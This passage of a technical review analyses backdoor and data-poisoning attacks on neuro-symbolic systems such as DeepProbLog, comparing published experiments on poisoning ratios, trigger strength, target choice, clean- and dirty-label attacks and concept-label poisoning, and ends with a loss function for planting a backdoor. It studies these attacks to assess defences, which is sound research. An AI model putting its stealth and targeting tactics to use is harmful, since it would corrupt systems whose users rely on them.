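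The only exception is the digit 9, since there is no digit 10. Every poisoned label for a 9 is impossible, and as explained earlier, the network learns nothing from an impossible label. If the network kept reading marked 9s correctly, the attack could succeed on only about 90% of inputs. BadNets averaged 92.6%, so the network must have misread some of the marked 9s. The plain network can learn the labels for 9s like any others, which may explain why BadNets did slightly better against it.

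In multiplication, the attacker's label is zc + 1. When c is 2 or more, this label leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by c, so no digit times c produces it. With context 8, for example, the answer for a 3 changes from 24 to 25, which isn't a multiple of 8. With context 0 the label is 1, and no digit times 0 is 1. With context 1, a marked 3 gets the label 4, and the network can satisfy the rules by reading it as a 4. The same works for every other digit except 9, whose label is 10. The only other usable case is a 9 with context 9, whose answer, 81, is the last in the list and becomes 0.

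In multiplication, 10 of the 100 combinations of digit and context have a usable label, compared with 90 in addition. The network could therefore have learned from only about 480 of the roughly 4,800 poisoned multiplication examples.

This calculation assumes that the answers are the whole numbers from 0 to 81 in order. The targeted experiments support this assumption because they use 13 as a target, which would be missing from a list of only the products of two digits.

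Corallo and colleagues attribute the multiplication result to the large number of possible answers, which they say makes it harder for the attack to learn a mapping that satisfies the rules. The number of answers can't be the whole reason, because the plain network chooses from the same answers, and the WaNet and ReFool attacks succeeded against it in 83% and 91% of cases. A more important reason is that adding one to a product almost never gives another product with the same context.

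The two explanations lead to different predictions. An attacker could change the label from zc to (z + 1)c, so that a 3 with context 8 would get 32 instead of 25. The number of possible answers would stay the same, but 81 of the 100 combinations would have a usable label. If the arithmetic is the main reason for the contrast, this attack should work almost as well as the one on addition. Corallo and colleagues do not report trying it. Their attacker could carry it out, because a data provider can see the context and choose the false answers.

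### A few usable examples can be enough

BadNets' average success rate on multiplication is 0.516, with a standard deviation of 0.420 over five runs. Three runs with a success rate of about 0.86 and two complete failures would produce these figures. The highest rate one could expect is about 0.9, because with context 0 the answer is 0 whatever the network reads. So the attack probably worked almost as well as it could in three runs and failed completely in the other two.

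The network doesn't receive the context as input, so anything it learns from examples with context 1 also applies to examples with other contexts. Once it classifies a marked 3 as a 4, the system answers 32 when the context is 8. The attacker's label for this case was 25, but 32 is also wrong, so it counts as a success. If only the attacker's own label counted, as in the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the success rate could not have been much above 10%.

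The triggers rank in the same order as in the targeted attacks that had one usable context in ten. A few hundred examples are apparently enough to learn a white square, at least in some runs, but not a faint warp.

### Clothing and driving

For clothing, the attack replaces each class with the next one in the list, so a marked T-shirt gets the label "trousers". The rules exclude trousers when the other item is also a pair of trousers, so DeepProbLog then returns the most probable class that the rules allow. If that class is "T-shirt", the answer is right and the attack fails. BadNets succeeded 99.7% of the time against the plain network and 78.3% of the time against DeepProbLog, and cases like this probably account for much of the difference.

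The rules made hardly any difference in the driving task. Each answer is a set of four yes-or-no actions, and Corallo and colleagues count it as correct only if all four match. The attack therefore succeeds if it changes any one action, and many wrong combinations of the 21 concepts do that without contradicting the rules.

### Rules can help the attacker

The WaNet result on addition is the clearest case in which DeepProbLog was more vulnerable than the plain network, but the gap depended on the strength of the warp. When Corallo and colleagues compared settings on validation data, WaNet at the lower strength succeeded in 40% to 56% of cases against the plain network and 76% to 85% against DeepProbLog. At twice that strength, the rates were 86% to 89% for the plain network and 87% to 88% for DeepProbLog, so the gap almost disappeared.

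The plain network could detect the fainter warp. At the same strength, WaNet worked well against this network in the targeted attacks on addition, where every marked picture received the same answer. The untargeted attack is harder to learn because the plain network has to learn how the answer shifts for each combination of digit and context. DeepProbLog can in effect subtract the context from the poisoned answer to get a label for the digit, so it has only nine shifts to learn (0 to 1, 1 to 2, and so on up to 8 to 9).

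If this explanation is correct, the same property that helps DeepProbLog learn well from little clean data also helps the attacker. Training both systems on fewer and fewer poisoned examples would test the explanation. The attack should still work against DeepProbLog when there are too few poisoned examples for it to work against the plain network.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A network can also learn wrong concepts when nobody has attacked it. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call this a *reasoning shortcut* and define it by two conditions. The network fits the training answers as well as any network of its kind could, and its concepts still differ from the true ones. In symbols,

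L(p) = max L and p(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X)

where L measures how well the system predicts the training answers, C stands for the concepts that the network assigns to an input X, and G for the true concepts. Because L is already at its maximum, further training on the same data gives the network no reason to correct its concepts.

Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network swaps the two concepts, reporting a red light when it sees a pedestrian and a pedestrian when it sees a red light. Either one requires the car to stop, so the car always stops when it should, and no test of its decisions would reveal the swap. The error becomes dangerous when someone uses the same network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives an arithmetic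 example in which a network swaps the digits 1 and 2 and still satisfies every addition in a small training set. The paper traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the possible shortcuts under idealised conditions. Let α be a function that replaces each true concept g with the concept α(g) that the network reports. The number of functions that fit the training data perfectly is

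Σ_α 1[K(α(g)) = K(g) for every g in the training data]

One of these functions is correct because it leaves each concept unchanged, and the rest are shortcuts. For example, a system might read one digit and report whether it is odd or even. The network could replace each of the ten digits with any of the five that have the same parity, which gives 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, functions that answer every question correctly.

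In the addition task of Corallo and colleagues, exactly one mapping α satisfies the rules. The context c is known, so α(z) + c = z + c holds only if α(z) = z. The same is true of their multiplication task, as long as some contexts are not 0. Corallo and colleagues suggest that an attacker could in theory exploit reasoning shortcuts, but their arithmetic tasks have none. Their attacks on addition still succeed, so a backdoor doesn't depend on reasoning shortcuts.

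Shortcuts are common when the data or the rules allow them. Marconato and colleagues trained systems to add two digits using only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. They scored answers and concepts separately with the F1 measure, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. DeepProbLog scored 85.1 on the sums but 0.1 on the digits. A system trained with semantic loss scored 99.3 and 0.2, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. On real driving scenes, DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts.

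### Accidental and planted errors

A system with a reasoning shortcut gets the concepts wrong on ordinary inputs but the answers right. A successfully backdoored system typically gets both right on ordinary inputs and both wrong when the trigger is present. Shortcuts also arise without an attacker or a trigger. In both cases, the answer follows correctly from the concepts, so the system's reasoning looks sound.

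The formal definition separates them less clearly. A network that reads marked 3s as 0s may fit a poisoned training set perfectly, and its concepts differ from the true ones, so it appears to meet both conditions. But Marconato and colleagues assume that the true concepts and the rules together produce every training label. Poisoned labels violate this assumption, so the theory doesn't currently cover backdoors.

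The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one may not work against the other. Marconato and colleagues recommend, for example, training the same network on several tasks, such as sums and products together. In an experiment with only three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0 when it trained on sums alone, 37.6 on products alone, and 99.8 on both. The extra task rules out concept assignments that fit one set of rules but not the other. It wouldn't necessarily stop an attacker who supplies both sets of labels and makes both consistent with the same false digit.

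### Measuring shortcuts after an attack

In another TU Delft bachelor thesis, *The Effect of Adverserial Attacks on Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Langeveld (2025) examined whether a BadNets attack makes DeepProbLog more prone to shortcuts. The two tasks were finding the parity of one handwritten digit and adding two handwritten digits together. The attack put a small square in the top-left corner of a picture and changed the label as if the picture showed a 0.

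Langeveld tuned the batch size, learning rate and weight decay of a clean model to maximize its accuracy, and used the same settings for the poisoned models. Langeveld then tuned the attack by varying the size and brightness of the square and the poisoning ratio. The most successful attack on both tasks used a 3 × 3 square at full brightness and a ratio of 10%. The untuned attack represents an attacker who only supplies data, and the tuned attack represents one who controls the training.

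The thesis calculates an upper bound on the "reasoning shortcut risk" rather than counting shortcuts. This quantity, which comes from earlier theoretical work by Yang and colleagues, compares the system's loss with the loss it would have if its concepts agreed with prior knowledge.

| Model | Parity: clean accuracy | Attack success | Bound | Addition: clean accuracy | Attack success | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
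| Clean, untuned | 77% | – | 1.2214 | 77% | – | 4.641 |
| Clean, tuned | 100% | – | 1.2718 | 99% | – | 5.6085 |
| Poisoned, untuned attack | 78% | 79% | 1.2681 | 70% | 76% | 5.6108 |
| Poisoned, tuned attack | 96% | 100% | 1.2792 | 92% | 100% | 5.6074 |

Langeveld concludes that adding any backdoor increases the number of shortcuts, and that the bound might help detect backdoors. The results don't support this. The right comparison is with the tuned clean model, which has the same settings as the poisoned models, and two of the four poisoned models have a lower bound than it does. Poisoning also changed the bound by at most 0.0074, while tuning the clean model raised it by 0.05 on parity and by almost 1 on addition. Langeveld acknowledges that the results come from only a few training runs per configuration, and one term of the bound is an estimate based on random guesses, so differences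 this small could easily be noise.

The bound is also a poor substitute for examining the concepts. It combines the size of the dataset, the number of concepts, the complexity of the rules, a measure of the network's flexibility, and a number ε that limits the probability of any wrong concept. None of these requires comparing the digits the network reads with the true ones, although the comparison would have been easy because every picture in this collection of handwritten digits has a label.

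Another problem is that Langeveld describes using the model's accuracy as ε, which should be close to 0 for a good network. One term of the formula is −ln(1 − (C − 1)ε), where C is the number of concepts. With ten digits and an accuracy of 77%, this term is undefined because it takes the logarithm of a negative number, 1 − 9 × 0.77 = −5.93. The actual calculation must have differed from the description, but it is unclear how.

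Parity allows millions of wrong assignments, while addition allows none if the training data contain every pair and the network reads each picture separately. (Pairs of equal digits are enough to show this, since α(z) + α(z) = 2z only if α(z) = z.) Marconato and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with all 100 pairs. None of the well-fitted DeepProbLog models learned a shortcut when the network read the pictures separately, compared with 96.7% when it read both at once. Yet the bound is more than four times as high for addition as for parity, and Langeveld takes this to mean that addition offers more opportunities for shortcuts. Any such bound may also be limited in what it can achieve, since *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result about bounding the shortcut risk.

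It is therefore still unknown whether backdoors cause reasoning shortcuts on clean inputs. One could test this by training clean and poisoned models from many random seeds and counting how often each kind misreads unmarked digits but still gives the right answer. Parity would be a good task because it lets the network misread digits in many ways and still answer correctly.

### Poisoning the concept labels

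Giving the network the correct concepts for some of its training examples can prevent shortcuts. In the experiment with 16 pairs of digits, adding both concept labels and a penalty for overusing a few concepts raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.1 to 88.0. Developers therefore have good reason to add concept labels.

If the attacker leaves the concept labels alone, they work against the attack. Take the marked picture of a 3 with context 8 and the false answer 0. The answer trains the network to read a 0, while the concept label trains it to read a 3. If the training objective gives the concept label a weight of λ, the loss for this example is

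−log p(0) − λ log p(3)

which is lowest when p(0) = 1/(1 + λ) and p(3) = λ/(1 + λ). With a weight above 1, the network should favour the 3 and the attack should fail, and with a weight below 1 it should favour the 0. This is the same kind of threshold as for semantic loss, except that here a correct label does the work of the rule.

An attacker who also changes the concept label to 0 removes this conflict, because both parts of the loss then favour the false reading. This can also make the poisoning more efficient. When the target is the sum 0, nine out of ten poisoned examples are wasted without concept labels, but a false concept label trains the network in all ten contexts. The false label doesn't raise the limit set by reachability, so the attacker still can't produce an answer that no concept leads to.

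Concept labels would also allow an attack that leaves the answer unchanged. In the car example, the attacker could add a trigger to pictures of pedestrians and change the concept label from "pedestrian" to "red light", keeping the answer "stop". The network could never learn this swap from the answer alone, because the rule gives "stop" for both concepts. The car would behave correctly with or without the trigger, so an attack success rate based on final answers would be zero. The backdoor would cause harm only in a system with other rules, such as the ambulance. It would be a reasoning shortcut, deliberately planted and tied to a trigger. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack.

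### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have tested attacks on concept labels in *concept bottleneck models*, which are networks with two parts. The first part, g, predicts concepts such as "white wing" or "short beak" from a picture, and the second, f, predicts the final class from those concepts. Unlike a symbolic program, f is also learned from data.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, introduced an attack called CAT, which leaves the training pictures alone. It changes a few concept labels in each poisoned example to a fixed pattern and changes the class to the target:

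(x, c, y) → (x, c ⊕ c̃, y_t)

Here c is the list of concept labels for picture x, though elsewhere it denotes the context. The trigger pattern is c̃, and ⊕ overwrites the chosen entries of c with those of c̃. The trigger is therefore a combination of concepts rather than a mark on the picture.

The attacker trains a simple classifier to separate the target class from the others, then picks the concepts that matter least to the classifier, because changes to these should attract less attention. The attacker sets the chosen concepts to 1 if most concepts in the dataset are absent, and to 0 if most are present. A stronger version, CAT+, selects concepts one at a time by how strongly they correlate with the target class. *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence, adds that the attack's strength depends on how many concepts are in the trigger.

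Lai and colleagues report that poisoned models remained accurate on clean data and that the trigger had a substantial effect, which they measured by writing the trigger pattern into the concepts of test examples. An attacker who can only change images would have to find or create one that makes g output the pattern, which is harder than adding a square to an image.

CAT's central mechanism doesn't transfer to systems like DeepProbLog. The attack works because f learns that a meaningless combination of concepts indicates the target class. Poisoned labels don't change a fixed program, so the combination leads to whatever answer the rules give it. CAT's preference for unimportant concepts would be a disadvantage, since changing a concept that the rules don't use doesn't change the answer.

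CAT could still work on systems that put a learned layer between the concepts and the answer. Marconato and colleagues used such a layer in their experiments with semantic loss. They suggest that its flexibility is why most of their remedies failed to improve the concepts in that system. The same flexibility would let an attacker teach the layer a false association.

The finding more relevant to systems with fixed rules is that false concept labels are hard to notice. Lai and colleagues point out that datasets with hundreds of concepts often contain incomplete, inaccurate and subjective labels, so a few altered ones don't stand out. An attacker could exploit this by combining false concept labels with an ordinary trigger in the picture. The trigger would give g something to detect, which the unaltered pictures in CAT do not, and the fixed program would carry the false concept through to the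 answer. Rules that connect many of the concepts would make false labels harder to hide, because the attacker would also have to change every related concept to keep the record consistent.

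## What the attacker can tune, and what it costs in stealth

An attacker who poisons data decides how many examples to alter, how strong to make the trigger, which picture should carry it if an example has several, which answer to aim for, and whether to change the labels. For most of these choices, the options that make the attack more likely to succeed also make it more likely to be discovered, but different people could notice each choice.

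| Setting | Who might notice | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning ratio | Someone who reads through a sample of the data | More altered examples turn up in the sample |
| Trigger strength | Anyone who looks at the pictures, in the data or in use | The mark is easier to see |
| Which pictures to mark | Whoever watches incoming pictures | The attacker has to mark the same pictures again in use |
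| Target label | Someone who counts the labels or checks them against the rules | One answer is too common, or impossible in its context |
| Changed labels | Someone who compares pictures with labels | The labels are wrong |

A higher poisoning ratio, ρ, makes the attack easier to detect by inspection. If a reviewer picks n examples at random and recognises any altered one on sight, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ. With 20 examples, that chance is 88% at a ratio of 10% and 18% at 1%.

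Testing the model's clean accuracy is a much poorer way to catch a high poisoning ratio. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of classifier on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors succeeded at least 96.7% of the time. Clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points on digits and fell by at most 3.3 points on clothing, even though some datasets were 20% poisoned. Mislabeling examples without adding a trigger lowered accuracy visibly.

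### The ratio test

Corallo and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio on the addition task. They do not name the trigger, but the success rates at 10% poisoning match those of BadNets. Each cell gives the success rate on the plain network, then on DeepProbLog.

| Ratio | Sum 0 | Sum 9 | Sum 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.009 / 0.009 | 0.101 / 0.101 | 0.058 / 0.058 |
| 1% | 0.009 / 0.009 | 0.101 / 0.098 | 0.058 / 0.060 |
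| 2% | 0.010 / 0.009 | 0.277 / 0.102 | 0.059 / 0.084 |
| 5% | 0.790 / 0.026 | 0.459 / 0.098 | 0.972 / 0.101 |
| 10% | 0.998 / 0.064 | 0.999 / 0.100 | 0.999 / 0.101 |

A trigger with no effect scores about 0.01, 0.10 and 0.06 on these three targets, and the attack did no better than that at ratios of 0.5% and 1%. At 1%, however, triggered pictures already formed a separate cluster in DeepProbLog's encoder. With the sum 0 as the target, the success rate on the plain network rose from 0.010 at a ratio of 2% to 0.790 at 5% and 0.998 at 10%, but on DeepProbLog it stayed below 0.07.

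The intermediate averages don't describe a typical run. In the multiplication task, BadNets scored 0.801 ± 0.395 on the plain network for two of the targets. For any set of numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation can be at most √(m(1 − m)), and it reaches this limit only if every number is exactly 0 or 1. For a mean of 0.801 the limit is 0.399, so a spread of 0.395 means nearly every run must have succeeded or failed completely. Corallo and colleagues don't publish the results of the five individual runs, but four must have scored near 1 and one near 0 to produce these figures.

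The same reasoning applies to the ratio test. The plain network's 0.790 at 5% has a standard deviation of 0.390, which again fits four successes and one failure. For the sum 9, the figures fit one success in five runs at 2% and two in five at 5%. Over all three targets, about 1 run in 15 succeeded at 2%, 11 in 15 at 5%, and all 15 at 10%. More poison therefore mainly raised the chance that a run would produce a backdoor, and the backdoors that were produced nearly always worked.

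DeepProbLog behaved the same way below its ceiling of about 0.1. For the sum 0 at a ratio of 5%, the mean was 0.026 with a standard deviation of 0.033, as one would expect if one run reached the ceiling and the other four failed.

When the target was the sum 13, a ratio of 2% was enough for the attack to begin to succeed against DeepProbLog but not against the plain network. DeepProbLog scored 0.084, more than halfway from failure to the ceiling, while the plain network scored 0.059, the same as a failed attack. This supports the idea that DeepProbLog's ability to learn from little data also helps the attacker, although the evidence is one target at one ratio.

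### One attempt or many

All-or-nothing runs matter because attackers differ in how much feedback they get. A data provider hands over the dataset once and may never find out whether the backdoor formed. If the chance of success is 80%, the attacker has to accept a 20% risk of failing completely. Someone who trains the model can measure the attack success rate, discard a failed model and start again with a different random seed. If each run succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

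1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.8 and three runs, this is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. Runs in these experiments took five minutes on average, so three would take about 15 minutes.

The trainer can also use less poison by repeating the training run. At a ratio of 2%, about one run in five planted the backdoor for the sum 9 in the plain network. Eleven runs would bring the chance of at least one success to 91%. But a trainer has less need to limit the poison. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious model builder can poison most or even all of the training data, while a data provider has to keep the ratio low to avoid alerting the victim.

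The 99.2% figure assumes that q is 0.8 and that failures come from the random start of training, so that each new seed gives a fresh chance. Retrying wouldn't help with a trigger like FTrojan, which failed on arithmetic every time, and no number of runs can exceed the limit set by reachability. Four successes in five runs are also compatible with a q as low as about 0.28, which would reduce the chance of at least one success in three runs to 63%.

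In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023), an attacker who provides training data first trains a substitute model on clean data, then uses it to choose which examples to alter. Most attacks choose examples at random, and He and colleagues found that the altered examples then formed a separate cluster inside the backdoored network, where a detector could find them. Choosing examples that the substitute could barely distinguish from the target class made the attack harder to detect.

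The substitute is a less reliable guide to how much poison the victim's model needs. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) measures a model's *resistance point*, the lowest poisoning ratio at which backdoor success rises rapidly. Changing only the training settings, such as the learning rate, made models three to five times more resistant, with a slight loss of accuracy. If the attacker's substitute needed 5% poisoned data, the victim's model might therefore need 15% to 25%. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also argue that when many users contribute the data, the attacker's effort grows roughly in proportion to the number of altered examples, since the attacker has to create accounts and get past moderators.

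Feedback also helped in Langeveld's thesis, where tuning the attack raised its success rate on DeepProbLog by more than 20 percentage points on both tasks.

### Number or share

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data, determines whether a backdoor attack on a language model succeeds. There is less evidence for image models.

*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) most directly tests whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples or their share of the dataset. It attacks CLIP, a type of model that learns to match pictures with captions. The experiment kept the poisoning ratio fixed and varied the size of the dataset. On both datasets, success rose quickly once there were enough poisoned examples and then levelled off. This suggests that the number matters, since success should have stayed about the same if only the share did. However,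 the poison was in the captions, and a larger dataset can also change how well the model learns in general.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoning 0.01% of CLIP's training data, or 300 examples in a dataset of three million pictures, can make an attack succeed almost every time. Even at that low ratio, standard outlier detection methods easily found the poisoned examples.

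Other studies change the number and the share together. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tested models that answer questions about pictures, the image triggers that worked poorly at a poisoning ratio of 1% all worked well at about 5%. But adding more poison can also make an attack less successful. In *BadBone* (2026), where the attacker trains an image network for others to build on, the success rate fell from 98.60% with 1,000 triggered pictures to 91.44% with 10,000.

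For neuro-symbolic systems, one can only compare different studies to judge whether the share of poisoned data matters. Guranda's 6 × 6 corner square succeeded on one-digit addition with about 300 poisoned pairs, or 10% of a small dataset. In Corallo and colleagues' ratio test, 480 poisoned examples, or 1% of a larger dataset, did not noticeably raise the success rate on either system. The smaller share may explain the difference, but so may the shorter training. Guranda trained for 20 epochs and Corallo and colleagues for five, so the networks processed poisoned examples about 6,000 and 2,400 times, respectively. The systems and triggers also differ. Training DeepProbLog on 480 poisoned examples with increasing amounts of clean data, for the same number of epochs, would give a clearer answer.

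### Trigger strength

An attacker can often make up for a low poisoning ratio with a stronger trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes this trade-off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two overlapping clouds of points, one per class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves those points a distance α in a fixed direction and gives them the other label. The paper calculates how large α has to be for a given success rate.

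A linear classifier detects the trigger only through the shift in the average position of the poisoned points, and its response depends on πα², where π is the poisoning ratio and α is the trigger strength. To keep this response constant as π falls, the attacker has to increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2). A model that can also learn a feature tuned to the trigger responds according to πα⁴, so α only has to grow as π^(−1/4). With a hundredth of the poison, the linear classifier needs a trigger 10 times as strong, and the feature-learning model needs one about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², which helps explain why accuracy tests miss backdoors. Seddik and Seddik also trained neural networks on digits, clothing and small photographs, and found that networks that could learn their own features needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning ratio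 than networks with frozen features.

This theory assumes unlimited data, so only the share of poisoned examples appears in its formulas, and it cannot show whether the number or the share matters. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) divides earlier theoretical results into those that give better guarantees when the poisoned share is large and those that require only a constant number of poisoned examples, although that number can be very large.

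A stronger trigger can also backfire. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, fix the strength of the trigger in use, as when a sticker on a road sign can only be so big, and vary its strength α in the training data. For one type of linear model, the weight that training gives to the trigger is approximately

Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and don't depend on α. It rises until α = √(B/C) and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that the model needs only a little weight on it, and the weaker trigger in use then has too little effect. Flynn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a deep network trained on two classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned.

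Visible triggers can also be larger than necessary. *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) tested attacks on a driving policy that learned by imitating recorded actions. With 5% of the "gas" frames poisoned, the effect of a square patch stopped growing at about 5 × 5 pixels, so a larger patch would only have been easier to detect. However, in tests for *RPP* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned examples, every attack performed poorly when both the poisoning ratio and the trigger were small.

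Corallo and colleagues tested the WaNet warp on addition at two strengths and with three sizes of the grid that defines the distortion. Each cell gives the plain network's result, then DeepProbLog's.

| Grid size | Strength | Sum 0 | Sum 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.729 / 0.009 | 0.792 / 0.083 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.945 / 0.011 | 0.964 / 0.096 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.924 / 0.010 | 0.890 / 0.090 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.977 / 0.029 | 0.909 / 0.092 |
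| 8 | 0.5 | 0.936 / 0.010 | 0.917 / 0.091 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.953 / 0.036 | 0.957 / 0.095 |

On DeepProbLog, the weaker warp failed completely when the target sum was 0, and doubling its strength brought partial success with the two finer grids. This roughly matches the exchange rate above. Only a tenth of the poisoned examples are usable for this target, and a model that learns features would need a trigger about 1.8 times as strong to compensate. The theory describes a far simpler model, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

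### Tuning on the models under test

Corallo and colleagues used these two tests to choose their main settings, a ratio of 10% and a warp with grid size 6 and strength 0.5. They ran the tests on validation data with the same kinds of model they later attacked, which the attacker they describe could not have done.

The results therefore probably overestimate how often a real data provider would succeed. The choice of ratio matters most, since an attacker who guessed 2% instead of 10% would have failed almost every time on the plain network.

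When testing how well the rules protect a system, it is safer to tune the attack too well than too poorly, because a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a worse one. However, the attack was not tuned especially well for DeepProbLog. At 10%, the attack on the plain network had reached its maximum for all three sums, while on DeepProbLog it was still improving for the sum 0. The experiments also used the weaker of the two warps, although the stronger one did better on DeepProbLog for this target. An attacker who tuned for DeepProbLog alone would probably have come closer to the ceiling, so the experiments somewhat overstate the protection for such targets. Tuning makes no difference for targets that no concept can produce, such as the product 13.

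### A better target costs nothing extra

Changing the target can increase the attack's success rate far more than raising the poisoning ratio. In the multiplication task, BadNets succeeded against DeepProbLog in 10.0% of cases with the target 24 and in 99.9% with the target 0, using the same trigger and the same number of altered examples. An attacker who knows the rules can calculate a target's reachability before altering anything. For the arithmetic tasks, assuming that all contexts are equally common gives almost exactly the values that Corallo and colleagues computed from the real frequencies.

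A reachable target can also be harder to detect. Suppose the victim checks, without looking at the pictures, whether any digit could give the labelled answer in the stated context. If the attacker changes randomly chosen labels to the product 24, six in ten of the changed labels fail this check. All of them fail if the target is the product 13, and none fail if it is the product 0. The product 0 is also harder to spot by counting labels, because about 19% of clean examples already have this answer, and poisoning 10% of examples at random raises the share to 27%. With the sum 0 as the target, the share would rise from 1% to 11%.

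An attacker can choose the target answer freely only if any wrong answer will do. An attacker who needs a particular answer has to accept how hard it is to make the system produce it.

### Clean and dirty labels

Keeping the original labels hides an attack from anyone who compares labels with pictures. *How Robust Is Neural-Symbolic Model Logic Tensor Networks Against Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Chiru, 2025), another TU Delft bachelor thesis, tested how much this reduces the attack's success. The tests ran a Logic Tensor Network on two tasks, adding two handwritten digits and finding the remainder when the first is divided by the second (modulo). The modulo task leaves out the digit 0. Chiru used 20,000 training pictures in 10,000 pairs, and usually trained for 20 epochs with 5% of the pairs poisoned.

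One attack used projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a picture in small steps so that a model becomes more confident in a chosen wrong digit. Chiru took ten steps of 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, so PGD changed no pixel by more than 0.05. Chiru also added a 6 × 6 square in the corner. The thesis also sets a limit of 300 on the total change, which has no effect on this scale. PGD needs a model to calculate the steps, so an attacker who only provides data would need a substitute model. The other attack blended each picture with a stored picture of another digit. The original picture's weight ranged from 10%, where the other digit dominates, to 90%, where the other digit is hard to see.

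For modulo, the attacker wanted the model to output the whole-number quotient instead of the remainder, so for 7 and 4 the target was 1 and the correct answer was 3. With clean labels, PGD succeeded about 15% of the time when both pictures carried the trigger. Blending stayed below 5% unless the other digit was plainly visible. Chiru tried poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 20%, and going above 10% did not help. With changed labels, PGD succeeded about 75% of the time on modulo, but changing the labels did not raise its success rate on addition.

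The 15% success rate is weak evidence of a backdoor. A network that read both marked pictures as random digits would give the attacker's answer for about 23% of pairs, because small quotients and small remainders are both common, so some successes could come from ordinary misreading. Blending with a weight of 10% has a similar problem, since a picture that is 90% a 2 and 10% a 4 looks like a 2. The 75% success rate is well above chance, but the PGD changes differ for each pair and push the pictures towards the digits the attacker wants, so the pictures may be working partly as adversarial examples. Testing the same altered pictures on a network trained on clean data would separate that effect from the backdoor's.

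Chiru's clean-label method also trains the network to ignore the alteration the attack relies on. Chiru altered pictures to resemble a different digit but kept the original answer, rather than marking only examples whose correct answer was already the target. Such an attack should do badly against any system, with or without rules, and on the addition task it also failed against a plain network. Its failure is therefore not evidence that Logic Tensor Networks resist clean-label attacks.

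The thesis presents its results as graphs, without tables of numbers, and its statements about clean accuracy conflict.

| Attack | In the abstract | Elsewhere in the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Clean labels, addition | Accuracy falls by roughly 35% | It falls from 95% to 50% |
| Dirty labels, addition | No figure | It stays at 95% |
| Dirty labels, modulo | Accuracy is not affected | It is unaffected in the discussion and 12% lower in the conclusion |

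A fall from 95% to 50% is 45 percentage points, or 47% of the original accuracy, and neither figure matches the 35%. The attack success rate on addition is also inconsistent, at about 10% in the abstract and 1% in the discussion. Chiru concludes that clean-label attacks are stealthy but weak, and that dirty-label attacks are stronger but easier to expose through a loss of accuracy. On addition, however, the thesis reports the large loss with clean labels, contrary to that conclusion. A victim could have noticed the clean-label attack by testing accuracy and the dirty-label attack by reading the labels. It is also odd that faint changes to 5% of the pictures, with correct labels, would nearly halve the network's accuracy. Another possible explanation is that the training run got stuck, as Logic Tensor Networks sometimes do on this task.

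Clean-label attacks can succeed elsewhere. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) tested poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 10%. On film reviews, the success rate was close to 100% with 1% or 2% of the data poisoned, while on hate speech it rose from 0 to about 60% over the whole range. Accuracy stayed near 90% at all ratios. On two of the three datasets, the gains shrank beyond 5%, while the risk that someone would notice the pattern kept growing.

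A symbolic program would make the usual clean-label method harder to apply. In the one-picture multiplication task with the target 0, the attacker could mark only examples whose answer is already 0, which are 19 of the 100 combinations of digit and context. Ten of these have context 0, and the network learns nothing from them. The other nine show a real 0, which the network can recognise without the mark, so the attacker would have to make those zeros hard to read for the network to rely on the mark instead. Corallo and colleagues changed the labels in all their attacks, so it is unknown whether this would work against DeepProbLog.

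## Supplying a trained poisoned model

An attacker who trains the model can do everything a data provider can. They can also choose the training objective, rewrite the code, use a second network to design the trigger, edit the finished weights, and discard failed runs and try again. In a neuro-symbolic system, this makes it easier to get the network to predict the wrong concept. Whether that concept leads to the answer the attacker wants still depends on who wrote the symbolic program and what the network receives as input.

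### A training objective for the backdoor

Guo and colleagues point out that an attacker with full control can write a loss function specifically to make the backdoor easier to plant. For a system like DeepProbLog, an obvious choice would be

Loss = −log P(y | x, c) − β log p(z* | τ(x))

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples. The second, weighted by β, trains the network to classify the triggered picture τ(x) as a concept z* that the attacker chooses. Like a false concept label, it does this whatever the context, so no triggered pictures are wasted on answers that the rules make impossible.

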